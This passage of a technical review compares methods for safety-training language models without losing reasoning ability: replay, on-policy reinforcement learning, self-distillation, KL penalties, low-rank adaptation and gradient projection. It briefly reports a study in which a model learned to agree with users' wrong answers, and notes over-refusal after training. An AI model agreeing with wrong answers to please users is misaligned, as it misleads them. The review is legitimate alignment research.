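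Replay also tends to protect only abilities similar to those in the replayed examples. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which users always proposed correct answers. The model learned to agree with wrong answers as well. Of the corrective examples they tried, only those about greatest common divisors prevented this on greatest-common-divisor questions. In a simplified task with made-up rules for seven groups of words, retraining on one group reduced accuracy on all the others to zero. Replaying a single word from another group usually restored little beyond that word, while replaying five words from one group began to restore other groups too. These results suggest that a replay set meant to preserve reasoning should cover mathematics, science and programming, and that tests should include problems unlike those replayed.

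### RL's Razor

The training objective can also keep a model close to its original behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They used either SFT or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which they ran with a reward only for correct answers and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and measured forgetting on six general tests, including MMLU and HumanEval. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less than the SFT models.

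Their proposed explanation is how far the model has moved on the new task, measured as KL(π₀‖π) on that task's prompts. They tested this on a small image classifier that they could train many times. The classifier had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original classifier gives probabilities of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "6" and 0.2 to "9". The closest fully correct distribution is 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "6". A classifier trained to label every even digit "0" would be just as accurate but would have moved much further.

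The team retrained the classifier on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. The classifier forgot even less with supervised training on the closest correct labels than with reinforcement learning. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation, a weaker but still strong relationship.

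Reinforcement learning stays close because it works on the model's own responses. It makes the rewarded ones more probable, which for a reward of 0 or 1 leads towards π₀⁺, the same filtered distribution that appears in *ThinkSafe*. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training converges on the closest correct solution under simplified conditions that large networks do not strictly meet. To check that on-policy data was responsible, they compared four objectives on the chemistry task:

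| | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy responses | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Responses from outside | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |

Where the responses came from mattered a lot, and learning from mistakes made little difference. This suggests that DPO on pairs written by another model would offer no special protection.

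A trainer can estimate the divergence without reasoning data by sampling the original model's responses to the training prompts and averaging log π₀ − log π. Safety training complicates the comparison because the divergence grows as refusals become more reliable, even if reasoning is unchanged. If the original model complied 75% of the time, reducing that to 1% gives a divergence of at least 2.9, and reducing it to 0.1% gives at least 4.6. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing runs that refuse equally often. *RL's Razor* includes no safety training, and its language-model tests mostly measure knowledge and common sense rather than long reasoning.

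### Reinforcement learning for safety

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on safety data. The reinforcement learning runs used the STAR-1 prompts, a separate model to score the responses, and REINFORCE++, an algorithm that clips each update and includes a KL penalty. R2D-R1 is another safety dataset with long reasoning. The reasoning column is the mean score on GPQA, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

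| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B: reasoning | AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: reasoning | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 0.26 | 67.7 | 0.40 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 50.6 | 0.41 | 59.9 | 0.43 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7 | 0.25 | 64.7 | 0.29 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5 | 0.59 | 68.1 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 0.66 | 68.5 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best safety scores and no overall loss of reasoning. But supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on STAR-1 caused no overall loss either, so the paper's general conclusion that SFT harms reasoning depends on the other two datasets. The remaining gaps of 1.4 and 0.4 points in favour of reinforcement learning are small, given that half of each average comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year.

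Training settings may partly explain the STAR-1 result. s1.1-7B lost 17 points when Xie and colleagues trained it on the same 1,000 examples for the same five epochs. Jia and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and batches of 256, for a total of about 20 updates. The models and tests also differed, but a run with these settings takes little compute to try before turning to reinforcement learning.

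SAVeR² uses more complex rewards. Sun and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 100 examples of safety reasoning, then select training problems that are moderately difficult for it. During GRPO, GPT-4o scores each response on whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether any part of the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether a refusal includes useful advice. The training data also includes reasoning problems with their own rewards, and the method removes the part of each safety gradient that conflicts with reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU for DeepSeek's distilled models.

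| Size | Before | SFT on STAR-1 | Ordinary GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.94 | 43.45 | 44.21 | 47.39 |
| 7B | 65.50 | 61.46 | 61.75 | 64.82 |
| 14B | 73.35 | 68.70 | 72.49 | 73.84 |

At every size, SAVeR² kept average accuracy within 1.5 points of the original and had the best average safety score. The 7B model scored 92.8 on safety, compared with 78.7 for ordinary GRPO and 44.0 before training. Despite its stable average accuracy, the 7B model may have lost some programming ability, since it solved ten fewer of LiveCodeBench's 166 problems. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, but MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about mathematics or programming at that scale.

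Ordinary GRPO, with a single reward for safe responses, lowered accuracy at every model size. On the 7B model it did no better than SFT. Jia and colleagues trained the same 7B model with reinforcement learning and found no loss, so the result seems to depend on the reward and the settings. On-policy training reduces the risk to reasoning but does not remove it. SAVeR² combines on-policy training with replay and gradient projection.

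### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a trainer may have only example responses. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed a way to train on-policy from examples. The same model plays two roles. As the teacher, it sees the question x and an example response c, with a request to write a response of its own. As the student, it sees only the question. The student writes a response y, and at each token the training compares the two sets of next-token probabilities. The loss is

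L = KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_teacher(y|x, c) ).

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The team found that the KL divergence in the opposite direction worked better in practice.

On a task that requires choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% with one in its prompt, so it could act as its own teacher. Its responses with the example had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, versus 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the same examples. In tests on three tasks, self-distillation taught the new skill without a significant loss on the six general benchmarks from *RL's Razor*, while SFT caused large losses.

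The experiment closest to alignment training fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers without any chain of thought. Conversational examples and short refusals also lack one.

| Training | Medical accuracy | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 4,612 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 3,273 |
| Self-distillation | 43.7 | 4,180 |

SFT made the model reason less and perform worse on the task it was trained on. In self-distillation, the teacher still wrote out its reasoning, so the student continued to do so. The experiment did not test the model on mathematics or programming afterwards.

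Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT when the model had 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for the teacher. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this. The method also did poorly at turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model, so it may be less suitable for a persona that requires a drastic change in how the model writes.

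A related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a program. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced it and reported a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead found that models trained on a series of tasks forgot more with SDPO than with GRPO, and sometimes collapsed. They traced this to a feedback loop in which the student picks up an oddity from the teacher, the teacher's weights follow the student's, and the oddity grows stronger. They conclude that on-policy data is not enough, and that self-distillation works when the teacher is stable and its token-by-token guidance is reliable.

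The objection concerns SDPO, but a teacher that follows the student creates the same risk in the original method. Freezing the teacher would break the feedback loop between them. In a safety test on Qwen3-0.6B, *ThinkSafe* froze the teacher and gave it the refusal instruction instead of an example. Reasoning accuracy went from 45.0% to 45.7%, and the failure rate fell from 48.2% to 28.9%. Training took 37 hours, compared with about three for ThinkSafe's own method, including data generation.

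### The KL penalty

A KL penalty can be added to any of these objectives:

L = L_new + β × (mean KL(π₀‖π) over reference prompts).

The choice of prompts matters as much as the value of β. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning applies only to the prompts used to train the new behaviour, which is probably why strengthening it did not fully restore InstructGPT's lost scores. To protect reasoning, the penalty should apply to reasoning problems, because there it does not directly oppose refusals or a new tone.

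Such a penalty is closely related to replay. If the replayed responses come from the original model, the average replay loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both. But the penalty provides more information per token. If the original model would continue with "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 40% of the time, a replayed example contains only one of these words, while the penalty uses both probabilities.

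In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, *ThinkSafe* replaces the ordinary loss on harmless prompts with a KL penalty and compares the result with GRPO.

| Method | Reasoning | Failure rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.95 | 48.22 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 43.97 | 29.65 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with KL penalty | 45.5 | 26.4 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 45.7 | 37.0 | 21.3 |

The penalty raised reasoning accuracy by 1.5 points, improved safety and added 0.4 hours to training. These results come from one very small model, but they suggest that a penalty on suitable prompts can provide much of the protection of reinforcement learning in a fraction of the time.

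The additional time comes from running the original model alongside the new one. A frozen copy of a model with 7 billion weights also takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Low-rank adaptation can avoid the copy, because switching off the correction recovers the original model. A large β also slows or prevents learning wherever the new behaviour conflicts with the reference responses. As an alternative, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes using the clipping from PPO to limit how far the model drifts during SFT.

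Azarbal and colleagues compared a KL penalty with six other ways of using the same alignment examples. In the medical experiment, the penalty and DPO best combined learning the narrow task with good general behaviour, ahead of replay, gradient projection and a method that adjusts low-rank updates after training. The penalty probably beat replay because the alignment answers came from outside the model. Replay trained the model to reproduce those answers, whereas the penalty kept its probabilities on the same text close to their original values.

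In the greatest-common-divisor experiment, the penalty also looked promising, but gradient projection did best. The uncertainty across the six training runs was large, so the order of the methods could easily change. Both experiments tested ways to preserve good conduct while the model learned something else, so the ranking might differ when the skill at risk is long mathematical reasoning.

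## Using plain low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs no reward, reference data or rewritten responses, so it is the easiest protective measure to try. The correction it adds to each weight matrix responds to only a few of that matrix's input directions. How well this protects reasoning depends on whether reasoning uses those directions and on how large the correction grows.

### Learning less and forgetting less

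Much of LoRA's reputation for protecting old skills comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, then averaged its scores, from 0 to 1, on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the average was 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.545 with full training, which changes all the weights. After training on programming instructions, it was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full training. After training on mathematics instructions, the two methods were nearly equal, with 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 for full training. Lower ranks generally forgot less, but LoRA also learned less programming than full training.

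*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. It compared the two methods on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, using six classification tasks on which both reached the same accuracy. LoRA still forgot less at the usual settings, but it forgot more at some others.

Refusing harmful requests takes much less learning than programming does. Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to make most of a model's responses safe. So using a method that learns less might be only a small disadvantage in safety training.

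### Refusal training on three reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on three of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. They used DirectRefusal, the dataset that lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning accuracy by 31 points, and compared five epochs of full training with ten epochs of LoRA. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The LoRA corrections had rank 1 and applied only to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of the network that process each token separately. The attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stayed frozen.

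After every epoch, the researchers measured safety on StrongREJECT and reasoning on AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of short Python problems. They sampled eight responses per reasoning question, each with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but much worse at reasoning. LoRA reached similar safety while keeping reasoning close to the original level. With LoRA, the 7B model improved on the reasoning tests, the 8B model lost a little on AIME, and the 14B model lost a little on AIME and both programming tests. A second safety test, BeaverTails, showed the same pattern. The small losses in the *ThinkSafe* experiments, which all used LoRA, are consistent with these results.

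Some of LoRA's advantage in programming may come from fewer mistaken refusals. The standard testing software begins each response with a line announcing a Python script, which makes the model start writing code immediately. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this line because it made reasoning models skip their thinking and hid that the fully trained models often refused without it. They suspect the line also distorted the programming scores in *SafeChain*. Their study did not include a test such as XSTest to measure how often each model refused harmless questions.

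### Rank, matrices and layers

The researchers then varied the LoRA settings on the 14B model and compared Pareto frontiers across the ten epochs.

| Setting | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 and several higher ranks | Rank 1 was best on AIME and close to best on GPQA |
| Part of the network | MLPs only, or MLPs and attention | About equal |
| Matrix within each MLP | gate, up-projection, down-projection or all three | The up-projection alone often matched all three, and did better on programming |
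| Position among the 48 layers | 5–20, 17–32 or 25–40 | Layers 17–32 were best, matching all layers on AIME and GPQA but falling slightly behind on programming |

In these models, the gate and the up-projection each map a token's vector to a longer one. The network multiplies the two longer vectors entry by entry, and the down-projection shortens the result. The best correction changed one of the two vectors being multiplied, in the middle third of the network. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many as the matrix contains.

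These results show that rank 1 can be enough for refusals. The evidence that it beats higher ranks is weaker, because it comes from one model and AIME has only 30 problems. Some of the difference between ranks could also come from LoRA's scaling, which seems to have changed along with the rank. LoRA multiplies its correction by α/r, and the researchers set α to 16, so the multiplier was 16 at rank 1 and would be 1 at rank 16.

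### Stable rank

A matrix can have many non-zero singular values even though one of them accounts for nearly all its effect. Stable rank gives a more useful count by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square:

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁².

A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a rank of 4 but a stable rank of 103/100, or 1.03. If all four singular values were equal, the stable rank would be 4.

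Xue and Mirzasoleiman subtracted the 14B model's original weights from its weights after full fine-tuning on refusals. In most layers, the difference had a stable rank between about 40 and 100, whereas a rank-1 update always has a stable rank of 1. They conjecture that full fine-tuning changes many directions that refusal does not need, and that some of these changes damage reasoning.

The measurement supports the first part of that conjecture, since LoRA achieved similar safety with one direction per matrix, but it does not show that the extra directions caused the damage. One could test this without further training by keeping only the largest few singular directions of the update from full fine-tuning and measuring reasoning again.

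### A linear model of forgetting

To explain their results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a model with a single matrix W, which turns an input into a prediction. Each task has a target matrix Θ and a set of input directions that carry its signal. The inputs also contain weak noise in all the other directions, which the model should ignore. The expected loss is

L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖(I − P)W‖²,

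where P keeps only the signal directions, s and σ are the sizes of the signal and the noise, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures errors on the signal and the second measures responses to noise. The researchers scale both tasks so that always predicting zero gives a loss of C.

The base task stands for reasoning and has the target Θ_base, while the fine-tuning task stands for safety and has the target Θ_ft. Training starts at Θ_base. If full training runs until the loss stops falling, it ends exactly at Θ_ft. By then the noise term has completely erased Θ_base, and the base-task loss is at least C.

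LoRA can make only r independent changes. Suppose the fine-tuning task needs r_ft of them, leaving Δ = r − r_ft spare. If the new task's signal is strong enough, the best correction uses r_ft changes to learn the task and the rest to delete the Δ strongest directions of Θ_base, which reduces the response to noise.

How much this hurts depends on the stable rank of Θ_base, which the paper calls the base task's intrinsic dimension, d. By the definition of stable rank, the strongest direction holds 1/d of the sum of squares, and no other direction holds more. Deleting Δ directions therefore gives

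base-task loss ≤ C × Δ/d,

plus a term that vanishes as the noise becomes small.

With an excess of 1, the bound is C/1.2, or 83% of the loss from forgetting everything, when the intrinsic dimension is 1.2. It falls to C/118.5, or 0.8%, when the dimension is 118.5, and an excess of 10 raises that to only 8.4%. In simulations with these two dimensions, no rank performed well on both tasks at the lower dimension, while a wide range of ranks did at the higher one.

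A second result is a lower bound on the loss that remains after LoRA training. If the fine-tuning task has intrinsic dimension d_ft, a rank-r correction leaves a loss of at least C(1 − r/d_ft). A rank-1 correction to a task of dimension 10 would therefore leave at least 90% of the loss. In theory, then, LoRA is best suited to cases where the new behaviour is simple and the old skill is spread over many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusal is simple in this sense and that reasoning is spread out. They cite earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal, but they did not measure the intrinsic dimension of reasoning.

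### How realistic the assumptions are

The most doubtful assumption is that the two tasks' signals lie in perpendicular subspaces. Suppose instead that both tasks depend on the same input direction, where the correct output is 1 for the base task and −1 for the new task. Any correction that fits the new task then makes the base task wrong by 2. A rank-1 correction is enough to do this, so lowering the rank does not prevent this kind of conflict.

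Some overlap seems likely in a language model. A request for help making a poison and a GPQA question about organic synthesis share much of their vocabulary, and a reasoning model begins its response to either one by opening its reasoning block.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how much each update overlapped with the original weights of the 14B model. LoRA updates overlapped less than updates from full fine-tuning in most types of weight matrix, though sometimes only slightly. They also tried to reduce the overlap further, but a penalty during training made little difference. Removing the parts of the trained LoRA update that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights made the model less safe, so they scaled up the rest to compensate. The resulting model did better than ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on the other.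 Ordinary LoRA had lost little reasoning ability to begin with, so these results are limited evidence about what causes larger losses.

These measurements also compare the update with the weights, but the assumption is about the layer's inputs. A direction can be weak in the original matrix and still carry information used in reasoning. A direct test would require recording the layer's inputs during reasoning and measuring how strongly the update responds to them.

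The theory also assumes that training runs to completion. A short run of full training can avoid forgetting too, at least in the linear model. With a signal of size 1, noise of size 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of full training multiplies the remaining error in the new task's weights by 0.8 and the old task's weights by 0.998. After 20 steps, 1.2% of that error remains, while the old weights keep 96% of their original size. Forgetting then adds about 0.15% of C to the base-task loss, compared with up to 0.8% in the LoRA bound above. With either method, noise passing through the newly learned weights adds about another 1%. This small amount of forgetting is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result, in which about 20 gentle updates to all the weights caused no overall loss of reasoning.

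### Models that do not reason at length

To test the theory, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, to refuse harmful requests, and used three short language-understanding tests to measure how well it kept its old skill. This time, LoRA did not balance safety and the old skill well. They argue that following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, so even one excess rank does more damage. But the model was also much smaller than the other three, and the tests were different.

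Results on larger assistants show that LoRA can also work for models that aren't reasoning models. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three assistants on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. The attack column gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded in a separate test, WildJailbreak.

| Model | Training | Attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
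|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| | Full | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| | LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| | Full | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| | LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| | Full | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| | LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 |

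The Llama result is the most convincing, because LoRA and full training both stopped nearly all the attacks, but only full training lowered the mathematics score. LoRA left Qwen less safe than full training did, so part of its advantage there could come from weaker safety training. After full training, Llama and Mistral scored far below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless instructions, which probably explains much of the fall.

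LoRA also did better than replay. When the team added 12,000 ordinary examples to full training, Qwen scored 61.4% on MATH-500 and 16.3% of attacks succeeded. LoRA did better on both measures without any ordinary examples. With DPO, LoRA preserved Qwen's mathematical ability but improved safety less than full training did, with 29.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 16.0%.

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to the geometry of its updates. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original matrix, using the cosine of the angle between them. The largest cosines were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a low value is not surprising. The comparison also leaves out the thousands of weaker directions in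 the original matrix.

LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, but it changed the models' activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. This suggests that LoRA's correction acted fairly selectively on the requests it was meant to affect. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, so the same selectivity might not hold for long mathematical solutions.

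### Two cases where LoRA did worse

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SAVeR², reached a much less favourable result in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They trained two assistants on 10,000 safety examples using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Model | Training | GPQA, full | GPQA, LoRA | IFEval, full | IFEval, LoRA |
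|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 22.90 | – | 67.28 | – |
| | SFT | 24.58 | 24.92 | 57.12 | 51.20 |
| | DPO | 23.57 | 21.72 | 41.22 | 58.99 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 26.94 | 10.27 | 43.25 | 16.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.18 | – | 64.33 | – |
| | SFT | 34.18 | 32.83 | 57.30 | 51.39 |
| | DPO | 31.31 | 31.14 | 63.22 | 61.55 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 30.98 | 21.04 | 51.94 | 29.39 |

The collapse appears only when DPO follows SFT. After either stage alone, LoRA's GPQA scores were within 2 points of those from full training.

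GPQA offers four choices, so guessing would give about 25%. Llama started near that level, so a loss of scientific reasoning could hardly lower its score. The fall to 10.27% must have another cause, such as refusals or answers that the grading software could not read. Both models scored almost 100% for safety against the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT and did badly on IFEval, which fits either explanation. The drop is a serious failure for users, but it is poor evidence that LoRA erased the ability to reason.

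The other failure was in programming. In the TESSY experiments, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for nine epochs using LoRA with rank 8 and α of 16. Its scores on LiveCodeBench Pro and OJBench fell substantially, to well below those of the fully fine-tuned model. They suggest that even small updates can disrupt a reasoning model, and that LoRA may be unable to make the larger changes needed to adapt to the new data.

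Full training on the TESSY data also lowered programming scores at first, but they recovered by the third epoch and then rose above their original level. LoRA may have caused the same early drop without being able to learn enough to recover. This would fit Xue and Mirzasoleiman's limit on learning, since programming is probably a far more complex target than refusal. Their bound on forgetting does not apply, though, because the old and new skills were the same, so they could not occupy separate subspaces.

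### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues identified a way that LoRA itself can cause forgetting. They compared the ten strongest singular directions of each weight matrix after training with all the original ones. LoRA had often added a strong direction unlike any of the originals, which they call an "intruder dimension". Full fine-tuning almost never added one.

This makes Mou and colleagues' argument less reassuring, because a correction that points away from the original directions can become an intruder dimension if it grows strong enough. A layer's input may still have a small component along the new direction, which a large singular value amplifies.

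In a test of LoRA on RoBERTa at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and the two had a correlation of 0.97. At the highest rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task was not clearly related to the number of intruder dimensions.

The team then tested cause and effect by shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix:

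W_new = W′ − (1 − λ)s u vᵀ,

where W′ is the trained matrix, s is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its output and input directions. A λ of 1 leaves the matrix unchanged and a λ of 0 removes the intruder. On a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33% and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, and it suggests a cheap repair that needs no reference data. However, the team measured forgetting with general language and common-sense tests, so the repair needs checking on long reasoning.

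Intruder dimensions can also accumulate. When the team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each one, the model forgot more with LoRA than with full training, and it forgot most at low ranks. Sun and colleagues' SFT and DPO stages might have had a similar effect. But repeated training does not always harm reasoning. Mou and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen and Llama on three successive groups of jailbreaks, and neither model's MATH-500 score fell by more than one point.

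Other work also shows that a low rank does not guarantee that a model keeps its old skills. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified attention model in which forgetting appears to begin once the correction passes a certain size. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial loss of old skills with plain LoRA. Plain LoRA also collapsed in the experiments on NB-LoRA, a variant covered later.

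### What could explain the conflicting results

The learning rates differed greatly between the studies:

| Study | New behaviour | LoRA rank | Rate, full | Rate, LoRA | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | refusals | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | LoRA |
| Sun and colleagues | refusals, SFT then DPO | not given | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | full |
| Huang and colleagues | programming | 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | full |

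In both safety studies, the choice of learning rates may have favoured the method that did better. For full training, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used ten times the rate used for RealSafe and by Jia and colleagues, who found little or no loss of reasoning. Sun and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher for LoRA than for full training. Equal rates would not guarantee a fair comparison either, because LoRA updates the two thin matrices instead of W. A fair test would try several rates for each method and compare reasoning at the same level of safety.

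The number of epochs explains less. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA preserved reasoning better than full fine-tuning even though they trained it for twice as many epochs. With the batch sizes they report, that meant twice as many updates for the 14B model and four times as many for the two smaller models. Huang and colleagues trained for about 5,600 updates, but the model they trained with full fine-tuning kept improving throughout, so the length of training alone is unlikely to have caused LoRA's failure.

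The results on rank are inconsistent. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that lower ranks caused less forgetting, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman found rank 1 sufficient. Mou and colleagues found that models lost slightly more general ability at very low ranks and learned less safety at very high ones. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained models on a sequence of tasks, the lowest ranks caused the most forgetting. In their models trained on a single task, a fixed α of 8 caused more forgetting than an α of twice the rank, at the same accuracy on the new task. It therefore makes sense to report α along with the rank and to avoid changing the scaling by accident when comparing ranks.

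The kind of data probably matters more than the exact rank. LoRA worked well for teaching refusals in a single round of supervised training, but badly for teaching difficult programming. Familiar wording also helps. Xie and colleagues' 7B model kept its original accuracy when they combined LoRA with safety examples in the model's own words.

For safety training on a reasoning model, a rank between 1 and 8 on the MLPs is a sensible starting point. The trainer should check that safety has improved, because one of Xie and colleagues' LoRA runs preserved reasoning but left every safety score unchanged. If a DPO stage follows, the trainer should test reasoning and refusal both before and after it.

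There is less evidence for personas. Ibrahim and colleagues trained four of their warm models with rank-8 LoRA, and those models kept their GSM8K scores, but the study did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same model. A persona affects the wording of almost every response, so it may need a higher rank than refusal. One could start at rank 8 and increase it only if the trait remains too weak, testing reasoning at each rank.

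## Removing the part of a gradient that conflicts with reasoning

Gradient projection lets training change every weight but blocks updates along a few directions that matter to an old skill. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), by contrast, limits how many directions an update can use without restricting which ones. Sun and colleagues, whose LoRA runs collapsed when DPO followed SFT, proposed a version of gradient projection for safety training called orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA).

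### The procedure

Besides the safety data, the trainer needs a few small sets of reference data, each covering one ability worth keeping.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each reference set.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1. Divide the first gradient by its length to get u₁. Subtract from the second its component along u₁, then divide what remains by its length to get u₂, and so on. Drop any gradient of which almost nothing remains.
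3. For each batch of safety data, compute the gradient g_safe, subtract its component along every uⱼ, and take a step with the result:

g̃ = g_safe − Σ (g_safe · uⱼ) uⱼ, θ → θ − ηg̃.

4. Repeat the first two stages every K steps, because the reference gradients change as the weights do.

The safety loss itself stays the same, so the method works with both SFT and DPO.

For example, suppose a model has three weights and the gradient on its one reference set is (1, 2, 2). This gradient has length 3, so u₁ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). If the safety gradient is (3, 0, 3), its component along u₁ has size 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Subtracting 3u₁ = (1, 2, 2) leaves (2, −2, 1), which is orthogonal to the reference gradient because their dot product is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0.

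Adding a second reference gradient, (3, 3, 0), shows why the removed directions must be perpendicular to each other. Removing its component along u₁ leaves (2, 1, −2). The safety gradient has no component along (2, 1, −2), so the answer is still (2, −2, 1), which is perpendicular to both reference gradients. Subtracting the safety gradient's components along the two raw reference gradients separately would instead give (0.5, −3.5, 1). The dot product of this result with the first reference gradient, (1, 2, 2), is −4.5, so the step would raise the first reference loss.

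### What the projection guarantees

A small change Δθ in the weights changes a reference loss by approximately g_ref · Δθ. When Δθ = −ηg̃, this product is zero, because g_ref is a linear combination of the uⱼ and g̃ is perpendicular to all of them. The step therefore leaves every reference loss unchanged to first order.

The step also reduces the safety loss faster than any other step of the same length perpendicular to the reference gradients. Let v be any such perpendicular direction, with length 1. The part of g_safe that the projection removed is perpendicular to v, so g_safe · v = g̃ · v. This is at least −‖g̃‖, where ‖g̃‖ is the length of g̃, and equals −‖g̃‖ when v points opposite to g̃. In the example, the safety loss falls by 3 per unit of distance, compared with √18, or about 4.2, without the projection. At the same learning rate, one step lowers the loss by 9η instead of 18η, so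 plain gradient descent would learn safety more slowly with the projection.

OGPSA makes the same correction whether the safety and reference gradients agree or conflict. In this example they agree. The original gradients have a dot product of 9, so an ordinary safety step would have lowered the reference loss by 9η, and OGPSA's correction removed that improvement. If the reference gradient had been (−1, −2, −2), the ordinary step would have raised the reference loss by 9η, and the same correction would have prevented that increase.

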